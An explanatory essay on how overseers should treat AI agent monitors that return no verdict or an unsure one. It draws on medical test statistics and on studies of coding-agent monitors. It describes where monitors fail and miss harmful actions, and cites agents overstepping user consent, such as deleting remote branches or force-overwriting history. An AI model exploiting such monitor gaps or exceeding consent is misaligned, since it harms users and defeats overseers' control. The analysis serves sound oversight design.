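# How oversight systems should treat a monitor that cannot decide

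## What it means for a monitor not to decide

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other software. A monitor is a second model or program that judges whether an action the agent proposes may go ahead. Companies use monitors because the older safeguard, having a person approve each step, quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that people stop reading such prompts closely over time. By August 2026 the monitor that replaces those prompts was the default on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer agent that does the same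 job for Codex, the company's coding agent.

When an agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a directory, the surrounding software holds it back for review. The monitor receives the proposed action and a record of the work so far. In Claude Code, the record consists of the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor. The monitor then clears the action or flags it as harmful. Based on that verdict, a rule set by the overseer (whoever designs and runs the system) determines whether to block the action, escalate it to a person or a stronger model, or let it proceed.

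An action is "harmful" here if the user or the organisation, looking carefully, would want it stopped. This includes sabotage, as well as the well-meant overreach and honest mistakes that Anthropic mainly tuned its monitor to catch.

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the system lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Anthropic uses the standard statistical terms, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. It measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. The base rate is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. It matters because the other two rates have different denominators. If 20 of a day's 10,000 actions are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% stops about 100 harmless actions a day, while a miss rate of 1% lets through one harmful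 action every five days.

All of these definitions assume that the monitor gives a verdict. An undecided case is one that the monitor neither clears nor flags, and these cases arise in quite different ways.

### The kinds of undecided case

Sometimes the monitor produces no usable verdict. Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code lists several causes. The model behind the monitor can time out or run short of capacity. Its reply can arrive in a form the software cannot parse, or the conversation can grow too long for the model to process. A separate safety filter can also block the monitor's request because of something earlier in the conversation. None of these causes has to do with the merits of the action. Anthropic's software tells the agent so after a filter blocks the request, and OpenAI's does so after a timeout.

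A monitor may also reach a verdict that no longer applies. If a user's script changes a command after the review, the verdict applies to a command that will never run. Anthropic lists this among the cases where Claude Code may deny an action for lack of a verdict. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2025), a paper on medical tests, uses the term "interfering events" for incidents that either prevent a test result or alter one, which covers both kinds of problem.

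In the remaining kinds the monitor has worked, but its answer does not settle whether the action is harmful. These are unsure verdicts.

One source of indecision is a score near the threshold. Many monitors produce a number, such as a probability of harm, and flag everything above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, an action that scores 0.51 is flagged and one that scores 0.49 is not, though the evidence for the two is almost the same. Some medical tests treat a middle range of results as inconclusive. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a blood test for heart failure in breathless patients. Doctors rule heart failure out below 167 nanograms per litre, rule it in above 462, and consider anything between inconclusive.

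Evidence that cannot settle the matter is a different problem, though it may produce the same middling score. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and moved to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local copies. Even a much better monitor could not tell which from the same record. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), a paper on a monitor with a third answer for such cases, lists more of them: a payment with no amount, a file name that fits two files, an approval that someone relayed second-hand, and a ticket that the agent closes on the untested assumption that the problem is fixed. Such cases call for a fact from outside the record, usually an answer from the user.

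Another case is the unfamiliar input, which resembles nothing in the monitor's training data. Chen and colleagues trained their monitor on records from eight office services and some public test sets, then tested it on an email server absent from that data. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of acceptable actions that it needlessly referred to a person rose from 5% to 16%. The email test had only 198 records, so the sizes of these changes are rough estimates. Still, it is better for a monitor to refer more unfamiliar cases to a person than to give them confident scores that mean little, because then nothing marks those cases as undecided.

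*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection is for inputs in a region with little or no training data. Ambiguity covers both near-threshold scores and vague instructions. An overseer has reason to distinguish the two, since a stronger monitor may resolve a near-threshold score but cannot supply a fact that an instruction leaves out.

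Finally, two monitors can give different verdicts on the same action. Anthropic's monitor works in two stages, a fast filter that answers in a single token and a slower pass that reasons before it answers and checks only what the filter flags. When the two differ, the slower pass's verdict stands. The filter alone would stop 8.5% of harmless actions and the full pipeline stops 0.4%, so the slower pass clears nearly every harmless action that the filter flags. It also clears some actions that should be stopped, which raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% for the filter alone to 17% for the pipeline. A single monitor can also give different verdicts on the same action from one run to the next. Cursor, which has its own coding agent, ran its classifier repeatedly and used the cases with unstable verdicts to tighten it.

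### The medical vocabulary

Doctors faced this problem long before there were agents to monitor. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) uses the three terms in its title for results that are neither positive nor negative. Two of the definitions use a result's likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs among people with the disease divided by how often it occurs among people without it. A ratio above 1 means the disease is more probable than it was before the test.

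Shinkins and colleagues quote a definition of an uninterpretable result as one that does "not meet the minimum criteria constituting an adequate test". A urine sample that became overgrown with bacteria on the way to the laboratory gives such a result. The equivalent for a monitor is a case where it returns no verdict.

An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. A score near the threshold is an intermediate result.

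An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the doctor knows no more after the test than before. For a monitor, the closest equivalent is evidence that cannot settle the matter, but the match is only approximate. If mass deletions after a vague instruction turn out harmful more often than the average action, then "cannot tell" is weak evidence of harm, and the case is intermediate in the strict sense. The two terms overlap in medicine too. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) treats indeterminate results as a subset of intermediate ones. This follows because a likelihood ratio of 1 lies between that of a negative result and that of a positive one.

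Simel's terms include no separate category for unfamiliar inputs or for disagreement between monitors. If an input is far outside the monitor's training, one can treat the test as inadequate and its result as uninterpretable, even though the monitor returned a number. When two monitors disagree, their combined result has its own likelihood ratio, usually an intermediate one.

Shinkins and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between invalid results, which are uninterpretable or missing, and valid results that are inconclusive. Repeating the test is more likely to help when the result is invalid. A laboratory can often just repeat a contaminated culture, whereas a valid result in the grey band should fall there again, apart from random measurement error. Similarly, retrying a monitor may resolve a timeout but will not fix a vague instruction. Both kinds of result have exceptions. A conversation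 that is too long will still be too long on a retry, and Cursor's unstable cases suggest that random error in a model's verdicts can be large enough to change them.

### Why a two-way monitor hides the problem

A monitor that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" also encounters these cases, and it gives each of them one of the two labels. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) begin their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, by observing that an ordinary model gives an answer for every input, including those on which it will probably be wrong. Whatever determines which label the undecided cases get is therefore a policy, whether or not anyone thought of it as one.

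The policy can be written into a prompt, as when Anthropic deliberately instructs its fast filter to "err on the side of blocking". It can also be written into the code that reads the monitor's replies, where it is easier to overlook. *Context Over Content*, a 2026 paper on automated judges, documents such code in full. The program looks first for the words "safe" and "unsafe", then for common variants of them, then for a numerical score. It counts scores up to 2 as unsafe and scores of 4 or more as safe. If the score is 3, it sends the text to a small language model with the instruction to pick one of the two labels. The program extracted a verdict from all 18,240 judgments, which is convenient for an experiment but doesn't show that every reply was clear. In a working monitor with the same design, the verdict on a middle score would depend on which label the small model tends to pick.

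Code can also set a policy by accident. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026), a paper on models that screen content, describes a guard that emits two line breaks before its verdict. Software that read the verdict from the first position found no real probability on either label there. It recorded every failed reading as "safe", and so reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The fix was to check how much probability the two labels had at the position being read, and to treat a low figure as a format failure rather than a finding.

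Undecided cases also occur when the monitor reads and answers properly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. In one case, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent attempted a forced overwrite of history, which the user had not mentioned. In some of these misses, the monitor seems to have been unsure and to have answered "allow" because it had to choose between "allow" and "block". The published figures don't show how many of them a monitor with a third answer would have escalated.

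Sorting every result into one of two categories is defensible when someone openly chooses the rule for unclear cases. Netterström-Wedin, Matthews and Bleakley (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, pooled studies of ankle examinations and had to classify every patient as injured or uninjured. They counted uninterpretable examinations as injured because the cause was severe pain or swelling, which would make a clinician more likely to suspect damage. They counted intermediate results as uninjured because the test requires definite looseness in the joint. Readers who disagree with either choice can recalculate the results. Claude Code also has explicit rules for unclear cases, but they don't all treat uncertainty the same way. By default, it blocks a sweeping delete command when the monitor cannot tell what the command would delete, and lifts the block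 once the agent writes out the exact path. Uncertainty about whether a code repository is public does not by itself lead to a block.

### A running example

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. The numbers are invented and stay the same throughout. The table has six cells instead of the usual four, following Simel and colleagues, who proposed adding a third row for results that are neither positive nor negative. For now, that row includes both cases with no verdict and cases with a verdict of "unsure".

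| Monitor's result | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2 | 9,498 | 9,500 |
| Flagged | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Undecided | 6 | 434 | 440 |
| All | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The overseer lets cleared actions run and blocks flagged ones. The simplest policies for the other 440 are to let them all run or to block them all.

| Policy for undecided cases | Harmful actions missed | Miss rate | Harmless actions stopped | False-alarm rate |
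|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8 of 20 | 40% | 48 of 9,980 | 0.5% |
| Block | 2 of 20 | 10% | 482 of 9,980 | 4.8% |

The monitor and its verdicts are the same in both rows. Letting the undecided cases run allows 6 harmful actions through, in addition to the 2 that the monitor wrongly cleared. Blocking them catches those 6 but also stops 434 more harmless actions, which raises the total number of harmless actions stopped tenfold. Someone who knew only the miss rates could think these were two monitors of very different quality.

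The example's volume is realistic enough. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, or about 1% of those reviewed. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of what it reviews. Both rates fall between the 0.6% and 5% of all actions that the example's monitor stops under its two policies, though each company sends a different mix of actions to review. OpenAI's approvals and denials account for all 720 reviews, so the snapshot has no separate count of reviews that timed out, even though Codex reports timeouts separately from denials.

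Escalation would send 440 actions a day to another reviewer. The miss rate would then be between 10% and 40%, depending on how many of the 6 harmful actions that reviewer stops.

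## Giving the monitor a way to say it is unsure

Some of the example's 440 undecided cases are unsure verdicts, which the monitor could return only because someone gave it a way to report doubt. A builder can read a probability from the monitor and treat scores near the threshold as undecided, run the monitor several times and look for disagreement, or add a third label such as "unsure" or "ask".

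Any of these will produce undecided cases, which are useful only if the monitor reports doubt more often where it would otherwise be wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that withholds answers at random gives fewer wrong answers, even though its decisions are no better. In the running example, 440 actions chosen at random would include about one of the 20 harmful ones, and a reviewer would have to read all 440 to find it. The 440 actions that the example's monitor marks as undecided include six harmful ones.

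Calibration does not guarantee this. A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor can pass this test by giving the same probability every time. A monitor that gave every action in the example a 0.2% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer would not know which actions to look at. Something close to this happened in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which trained a small model to state its confidence. In two of three training runs, the model learned to state 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its stated confidence was less biased than before but almost useless for picking out errors.

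The overseer needs confidence scores that rank the monitor's wrong verdicts below its correct ones. The usual measure of this is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Scores and repeated runs

A score requires the least extra computation, because the monitor can produce it in the same pass as the verdict. The builder reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible label. This requires access to those probabilities, which Chen and colleagues did not have for the closed models they tested.

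The raw numbers also tend to be too extreme. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* (2024) found that several models that screen text for harm, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Newer models can have the same fault. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers but made a notable number of errors with over 90% confidence. With scores like these, an "unsure" band from 0.4 to 0.6 catches few cases and misses many of the errors.

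A builder can correct the scale by fitting the scores to labelled cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show the limits of this correction in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They had a model answer 2,000 trivia questions, asked it whether each answer was true, and released the answer only if the resulting probability exceeded a threshold. Averaged over two thresholds, the filter released answers to 71% of the questions when it used raw probabilities, and 36% of those answers were wrong. After they fitted the scores to 500 labelled examples, it released answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those were wrong. The fitting in effect made the filter stricter, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The AUC was 0.78 both times, because this kind of fitting stretches or shifts the scores without changing their order.

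Training a separate scorer on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong improved the order, raising the AUC to 0.85. The filter then released 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. On a second set of questions, which the scorer had not seen in training, 43% of the released answers were wrong. Under a scoring rule that penalised errors, the system did worse on that set than one that never answered.

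Repeated runs don't require access to probabilities, but ten runs for each of the example's 10,000 actions come to 100,000 calls a day. They may also reveal little disagreement. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each on identical input, and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and 91% of the verdicts were unanimous.

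A monitor's verdict can be wrong even when repeated samples all agree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) deals with errors of this kind, where a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples. If a monitor misread the scope of the user's consent in the same way each time, checking whether its samples agree would reveal no sign of doubt.

Varying the wording of the instructions exposes some of this instability. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a judge that called an agent's behaviour unsafe in every rerun, although the agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The verdict changed to "safe" when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy. Across the models tested, 53% to 72% of these verdict changes involved ambiguous cases or rewordings that may have slightly altered the meaning. Another 18% to 43% involved clear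 cases and rewordings meant to be equivalent. Disagreement is therefore a real but noisy signal, and some of the cases sent to a reviewer because of it will be easy.

### A monitor trained to ask

A separate label for uncertainty needs only one call to the monitor and no access to probabilities. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a guard labels each tool call "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". "Uncertain" triggers another check of whether the tool call stems from the user's intent or from instructions an attacker planted. *ToolSafe* (2026) also describes a guard with three classes. Getting a model to use the middle label for the right cases is difficult and usually takes training.

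Safety Sentry, the monitor from Chen and colleagues, labels each action an agent proposes "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The researchers assembled 9,203 labelled steps, each recording the task, the work so far and the proposed action. About half came from an agent working on live office software, including a ticketing system and a password store, and the rest came from five public test sets. Two language models independently labelled every step using a rubric of fourteen patterns. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set, on which they report 92% human agreement. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,767 steps and kept the other 1,436 for testing.

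The monitor gives each label a probability; call them E, A and R. If R is at least as large as each of the others, the monitor refuses. Otherwise the software computes

q = E / (E + A)

and compares it with a threshold. The action runs if q reaches the threshold, and the monitor asks if it does not. Suppose E is 0.50, A is 0.30 and R is 0.20. Then q is 0.625, so the monitor asks at a threshold of 0.68 and lets the action run at 0.50. Moving the threshold never changes a refusal, so the overseer can tune how often the monitor asks without retraining it and without weakening its refusals.

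But the rule ignores R once refusal has been ruled out, so it misses the doubt that matters most, which is whether the action is harmless or harmful. Suppose E is 0.50, A is 0.05 and R is 0.45. The probabilities are almost evenly split between running the action and refusing it, yet q is 0.91 and the action runs. A builder who copies the rule could also have the monitor ask whenever R exceeds some modest level.

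Chen and colleagues measure two errors at the boundary between "execute" and "ask". The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "execute" on which the monitor asks. The under-ask rate is the share labelled "ask" that it lets run. The last column below gives the share of actions labelled "refuse" that each model refused.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Refusals caught |
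|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Safety Sentry's base model, untrained | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 shows why both error rates are needed. It has the lowest over-ask rate in the table because it seldom asks, but it let through more than half of the actions that called for a question.

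The comparison with the frontier models (which newer ones have since replaced) is less impressive than it looks, because none of them had trained on the study's labels. The last row is the fairer reference because it shows the same small model, which scored 52% before training and 91% after. The table therefore mainly shows how much the model improved by training on 7,767 examples of a particular rubric, not that a small monitor understands risk better than a large one. The 0.68 threshold was also the best one on the test data itself, but this matters little. When the researchers repeated the exercise and chose the threshold on separate data, they got 0.65 and nearly the same results.

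A monitor using this rubric can also be sure that "ask" is the right answer. One of the rubric's patterns covers large irreversible actions, such as a public share or a big payment, which should go to the user even when the user has technically authorised them. The over-ask and under-ask rates therefore measure agreement with the researchers' view of when to interrupt someone, and a company with a different view would have to relabel the data.

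The right label can also depend on the user. Many of the tasks came with a short profile of the user's preferences, so an action that needed confirmation for a cautious user could run without asking for a permissive one. On pairs of cases where adding the profile changed the correct label, Safety Sentry scored 88% without the profile and 87% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 73% to 57%. In a separate test of 100 cases, making the profiles contradictory or out of date lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

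An over-ask rate of 5% would produce many needless questions in ordinary work, which has far fewer "ask" cases than the test set, where they made up about a third. If nearly all of the running example's 9,980 harmless actions should run without a question, a 5% rate means close to 500 needless questions a day, more than the total number of actions left undecided in the example. The monitor is fairly quick, taking 1.6 seconds per action against 3.8 for the agent's own step, so users would probably lose patience with the questions before the computing budget ran out.

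The researchers also looked for the best threshold on three individual services, choosing the one that minimised the sum of the two error rates. It was 0.78 for the password store, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. These values show only where this monitor's combined error rate is lowest on each service, though the researchers interpreted them as riskier services ending up with more cautious settings. Minimising the sum treats a needless question about a password as equal to a missed one, so someone who cares more about missed questions on the password store would set its threshold above 0.78.

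The monitor's accuracy dropped to 85% on the email server absent from its training, and its under-ask rate rose from 5% to 8%. It still caught 94% of the actions it should refuse. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5, or nine records out of 198, partly because Claude did better on this set than on the main one. Claude asked needlessly less often than the monitor (12% against 16%) but let 21% of the "ask" cases run.

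### Doubt that the label itself produces

Adding a label can also change how a model answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems from two collections. Each problem listed some facts and a hypothesis that was definitely true or false. The models answered once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third.

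With "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems. On the harder collection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 78% correct to 53% and chose "Unknown" 42% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano dropped from 62% to 23% and chose it 69% of the time. On the easier collection, both models lost about 12 points.

The researchers then took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and made the model answer. The models were right about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share *k* of these answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 66% implies that the models could have answered about 32% of the problems they declined.

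That third is uncertain in both directions. The rerun was a second attempt within the same conversation, and the follow-up message told the model to pay more attention and assured it that the problem could be reasoned out. Some of the 66% may come from the encouragement and the extra try. Accuracy in the rerun also ranged from 52.5% to 83% across models and collections. The lowest figure belongs to GPT-5.4-nano on the harder collection, where it had also given the most "Unknown" answers. When it had to answer, it did no better than a coin toss, so most of its doubt seems to have been justified. The models also ran on a partner company's servers, and the researchers say they performed very differently from the public versions.

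Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. Their most striking evidence is that models chose an unrelated word such as "Triangular" nearly as often as "Unknown". The prompts weaken this inference. When the researchers added the third option, they also changed the instruction from deciding whether the hypothesis was true or false to deciding whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". They kept that wording when they changed the label to "Triangular", so a model had good reason to take the odd word for the missing third answer. When they added "Unknown" to four-option questions, they left the instruction unchanged, and the effect nearly vanished.

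A more modest reading of the results is that some models, when allowed to answer "Unknown", stop before completing the chain of reasoning and report that no conclusion follows. They chose "Unknown" more often as the proofs got longer. A monitor with an "unsure" label could similarly overlook the message in which the user gave permission, and report that the record is unclear. Rerunning the monitor would often not help, since the models repeated "Unknown" on all three further tries for 66% of these problems.

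However, the models chose "Unknown" 85% of the time when the facts did not settle the hypothesis, compared with 34.5% when they did. In a separate family of models, instruction training increased abstention, but this increase largely disappeared in the larger models.

### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Moon found a still larger effect of wording in twelve small open models answering factual questions. When the prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, the stated threshold hardly mattered. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point.

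An instruction such as "say unsure if you are less than 90% confident" may therefore give the overseer no control over how sure the monitor has to be before it answers. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

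Alternatively, the model can always answer, and ordinary software can filter the answers by comparing the model's score with the threshold. Moon tried this on the same questions. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and 90%, the share answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, while models that decided for themselves when to answer did so for 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The scores have to come from labelled cases like those the system will meet. In one of Moon's tests, a filter fitted to 100 labelled questions did worse than never answering, and one fitted to 200 did better. At the 75% threshold, a filter fitted to one set of questions and applied to another also did worse than never answering.

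Builders could also try to train the model to judge when to abstain. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared that approach with an outside threshold, holding coverage (the share of questions answered) equal. One training method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstention in between. The model trained this way made fewer errors than the original model with a threshold. The researchers then split this advantage into how much the training had improved the answers and how well each system chose what to withhold.

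Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% with a threshold on the average probability of the answer's words, but 84.6% with a threshold on the variety of meanings among several sampled answers. So with a good enough measure of doubt, an outside threshold worked just as well for choosing which questions to decline, and TruthRL's remaining advantage was better answers.

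One study trained models purely for accuracy and left abstention to a threshold on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At equal coverage (the share of questions answered), this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's. The advantage was narrow, since the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons and the average gain came from one of the three models. But it gave much more control over coverage, because the threshold can be set anywhere, while retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention usually moved coverage by less than five points.

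A probe adds little computation per case, while the sampling method needs several answers and a comparison of their meanings. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the builder should refit the probe after each round of training. These experiments used factual questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work. Safety Sentry's design is at least consistent with the results, since it learns the labels in training but uses a threshold outside the model to decide between "execute" and "ask".

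### A check to run before deployment

A builder can test whether an "unsure" label marks real doubt by running the monitor on the same cases with and without the label, using cases whose correct answers are known. The two runs should be separate conversations with instructions that differ only in the label, which avoids the two main problems in the logic experiment. The builder then takes the cases the monitor called unsure and checks how often it was right about them in the run without the label.

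Harmful and harmless cases need separate counts, because a monitor that cleared everything in the running example would be right 99.8% of the time. Among the cases it decides, the example's monitor is right on 12 of 14 harmful actions (86%) and 9,498 of 9,546 harmless ones (99.5%). For simplicity, this example treats all 440 undecided cases as unsure verdicts. If the monitor gets 3 of the 6 harmful actions and 217 of the 434 harmless ones right without the label, it is doing no better than chance on these cases, and the label is sending the right ones to review. If it gets 5 of the 6 and 430 of the 434 right, it is about as accurate on these cases as on the rest, and the label mostly adds unnecessary work. Six harmful cases are too few to tell these outcomes apart, so the test set needs many more than occur in a normal day.

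Some test cases should be ones that the record does not settle, like the request to clean up old branches. Accuracy in the run without the "unsure" label means little for these, so the builder should check that the monitor chooses "unsure" much more often on them than on cases the record settles. It is also worth comparing the verdicts on cases that the monitor decides in both runs, since adding the label may have changed some of those too.

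The last step is to repeat the run that includes the label, making small changes to the prompt. Moon trained one model to abstain, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 90%.

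## What an undecided result says about the case

An undecided result can be a sign that an action is riskier than average. In the running example, 6 of the 440 undecided actions are harmful, or 1.4%, which is about seven times the 0.2% rate for all actions. An overseer who treated the undecided actions as average, on the grounds that the monitor had learned nothing about them, would underestimate their risk.

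The likelihood ratio of an undecided result measures this difference:

P(undecided given harmful) / P(undecided given harmless)

The example's monitor is undecided on 6 of the 20 harmful actions (30%) and on 434 of the 9,980 harmless ones (4.35%), so the ratio is about 6.9. Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the risk. The probability that an undecided action is harmful equals P(undecided given harmful) × P(harmful) / P(undecided). The probability that it is harmless has the same form and the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

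odds of harm after the result = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the result are 20 to 9,980, or 0.0020. Multiplying by 6.9 gives new odds of 0.0138, and dividing by 1.0138 converts them to a probability of 1.4%. The same steps work for the other two results.

| Monitor's result | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Likelihood ratio | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
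| Cleared | 10% | 95.2% | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Undecided | 30% | 4.35% | 6.9 | 1.4% |
| Flagged | 60% | 0.5% | 125 | 20% |

An undecided action is much less risky than a flagged one but about 65 times as risky as a cleared one.

The counts alone give the 1.4% figure (6 divided by 440), but the ratio is useful when the base rate changes. If the same monitor were used on a team where 1% of actions were harmful, an undecided action there would have a 6.5% chance of being harmful. This assumes that the monitor is undecided on the same shares of harmful and harmless actions as before, which the overseer would have to check.

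The ratio can also be below 1. This happens when a monitor is undecided mainly about unusual but harmless work, and its undecided cases are then safer than average. The overseer can tell which kind of monitor it has only by collecting data, and medicine has examples of such data.

### Prenatal tests that return no result

From about the tenth week of pregnancy, the mother's blood usually contains enough DNA from the placenta for a laboratory to screen for trisomies, disorders in which the fetus has an extra copy of a chromosome. Trisomy 21, or Down syndrome, is the most common, and trisomies 18 and 13 are rarer. The placenta's share of the free-floating DNA in the blood, called the fetal fraction, is about 3% to 13%, according to *Screening for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities*, a 2020 bulletin from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The test returns no result if the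 fetal fraction is too low or the laboratory cannot interpret the DNA pattern. This happens in roughly 1% to 5% of tests, according to *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies*, a 2025 review.

Norton and others published a trial of 18,510 women in 2015. *Accuracy of non-invasive prenatal testing using cell-free DNA* reports that 1 in 38 of the women whose test gave no result carried a fetus with an abnormal number of chromosomes, compared with 1 in 236 in the whole group. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 6.4 for a missing result, close to the running example's.

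The later SMART trial found a smaller difference. Its researchers genetically confirmed the outcomes of all 17,851 pregnancies they analysed, including those where the screening test had failed. Norton, MacPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Obstetrical, perinatal, and genetic outcomes associated with nonreportable prenatal cell-free DNA screening*, report that the first test gave no result for 602 women (3.4%). Ten of these pregnancies (1.7%) had a trisomy, compared with 0.7% of those with a result. The test failed in 10 of 133 pregnancies with a trisomy (7.5%) and 592 of 17,718 without one (3.3%), a ratio of 2.25.

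The counts from a smaller study of women at much higher risk, also in the 2016 accuracy review, give the same ratio of 2.25. In that study, 23% of the pregnancies without a result had a chromosomal disorder, compared with 11% of those with a result. The same ratio therefore corresponded to a 1.7% risk for pregnancies without a result in one population and a 23% risk in the other. The exact match is partly luck, since only 10 affected pregnancies in one study and 20 in the other lacked a result, and the 2015 trial shows that the ratio can differ between studies.

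A failed test is informative because a small or poorly working placenta can release less DNA, and such placentas may be more common with some chromosomal disorders. The SMART data fit this explanation. The test failed in 5 of 15 pregnancies with trisomy 13, where the median fetal fraction was 5.9%. It failed in only 3 of 100 with Down syndrome, where the median was 9.7%, close to that of the whole group. The ratio was therefore about 10 for trisomy 13, though from very few cases. It was about 0.9 for Down syndrome, so a failed test gave the doctor almost no information about that condition.

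A monitor's single ratio can hide the same variation. The monitor in the example might be undecided on many of the agent's honest mistakes but on none of its well-disguised data thefts. The average of 6.9 could not then be used to estimate the risk of theft.

Some of the extra risk may also come from facts the doctor already knows. Women whose test failed were heavier on average and further into pregnancy. After Norton and colleagues adjusted for the mother's age and the stage of pregnancy, the odds of a trisomy were still 2.1 times as high after a failed test (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.0). If deletions on live systems are already known to be risky, an overseer can make a similar check by comparing undecided deletions with other deletions.

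Professional bodies advise doctors not to treat a missing result as reassuring. Contemporary OB/GYN reported that by 2015 ACOG was recommending that women without a result receive genetic counselling and be offered a detailed ultrasound and a diagnostic test. The 2020 bulletin again describes these women as at increased risk, and its comparison of screening methods counts failed tests as positive results. Diagnostic tests such as amniocentesis examine cells from the pregnancy itself and carry a risk of miscarriage. *Cell-Free DNA Screening* (November 2025), a leaflet from the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, puts that risk below 0.5%.

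### The "observe" group in heart-attack testing

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Under a European Society of Cardiology protocol, they measure it on arrival and, unless the first value is conclusive, again after an hour. Low and steady values rule out a heart attack, and a high value or a clear rise rules one in. Patients who meet neither condition go into an "observe" group.

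The undecided group is large. It made up 22% to 37% of patients, depending on the cohort, in a pooled analysis discussed in *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*, and 40% of the 407 patients in *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction*.

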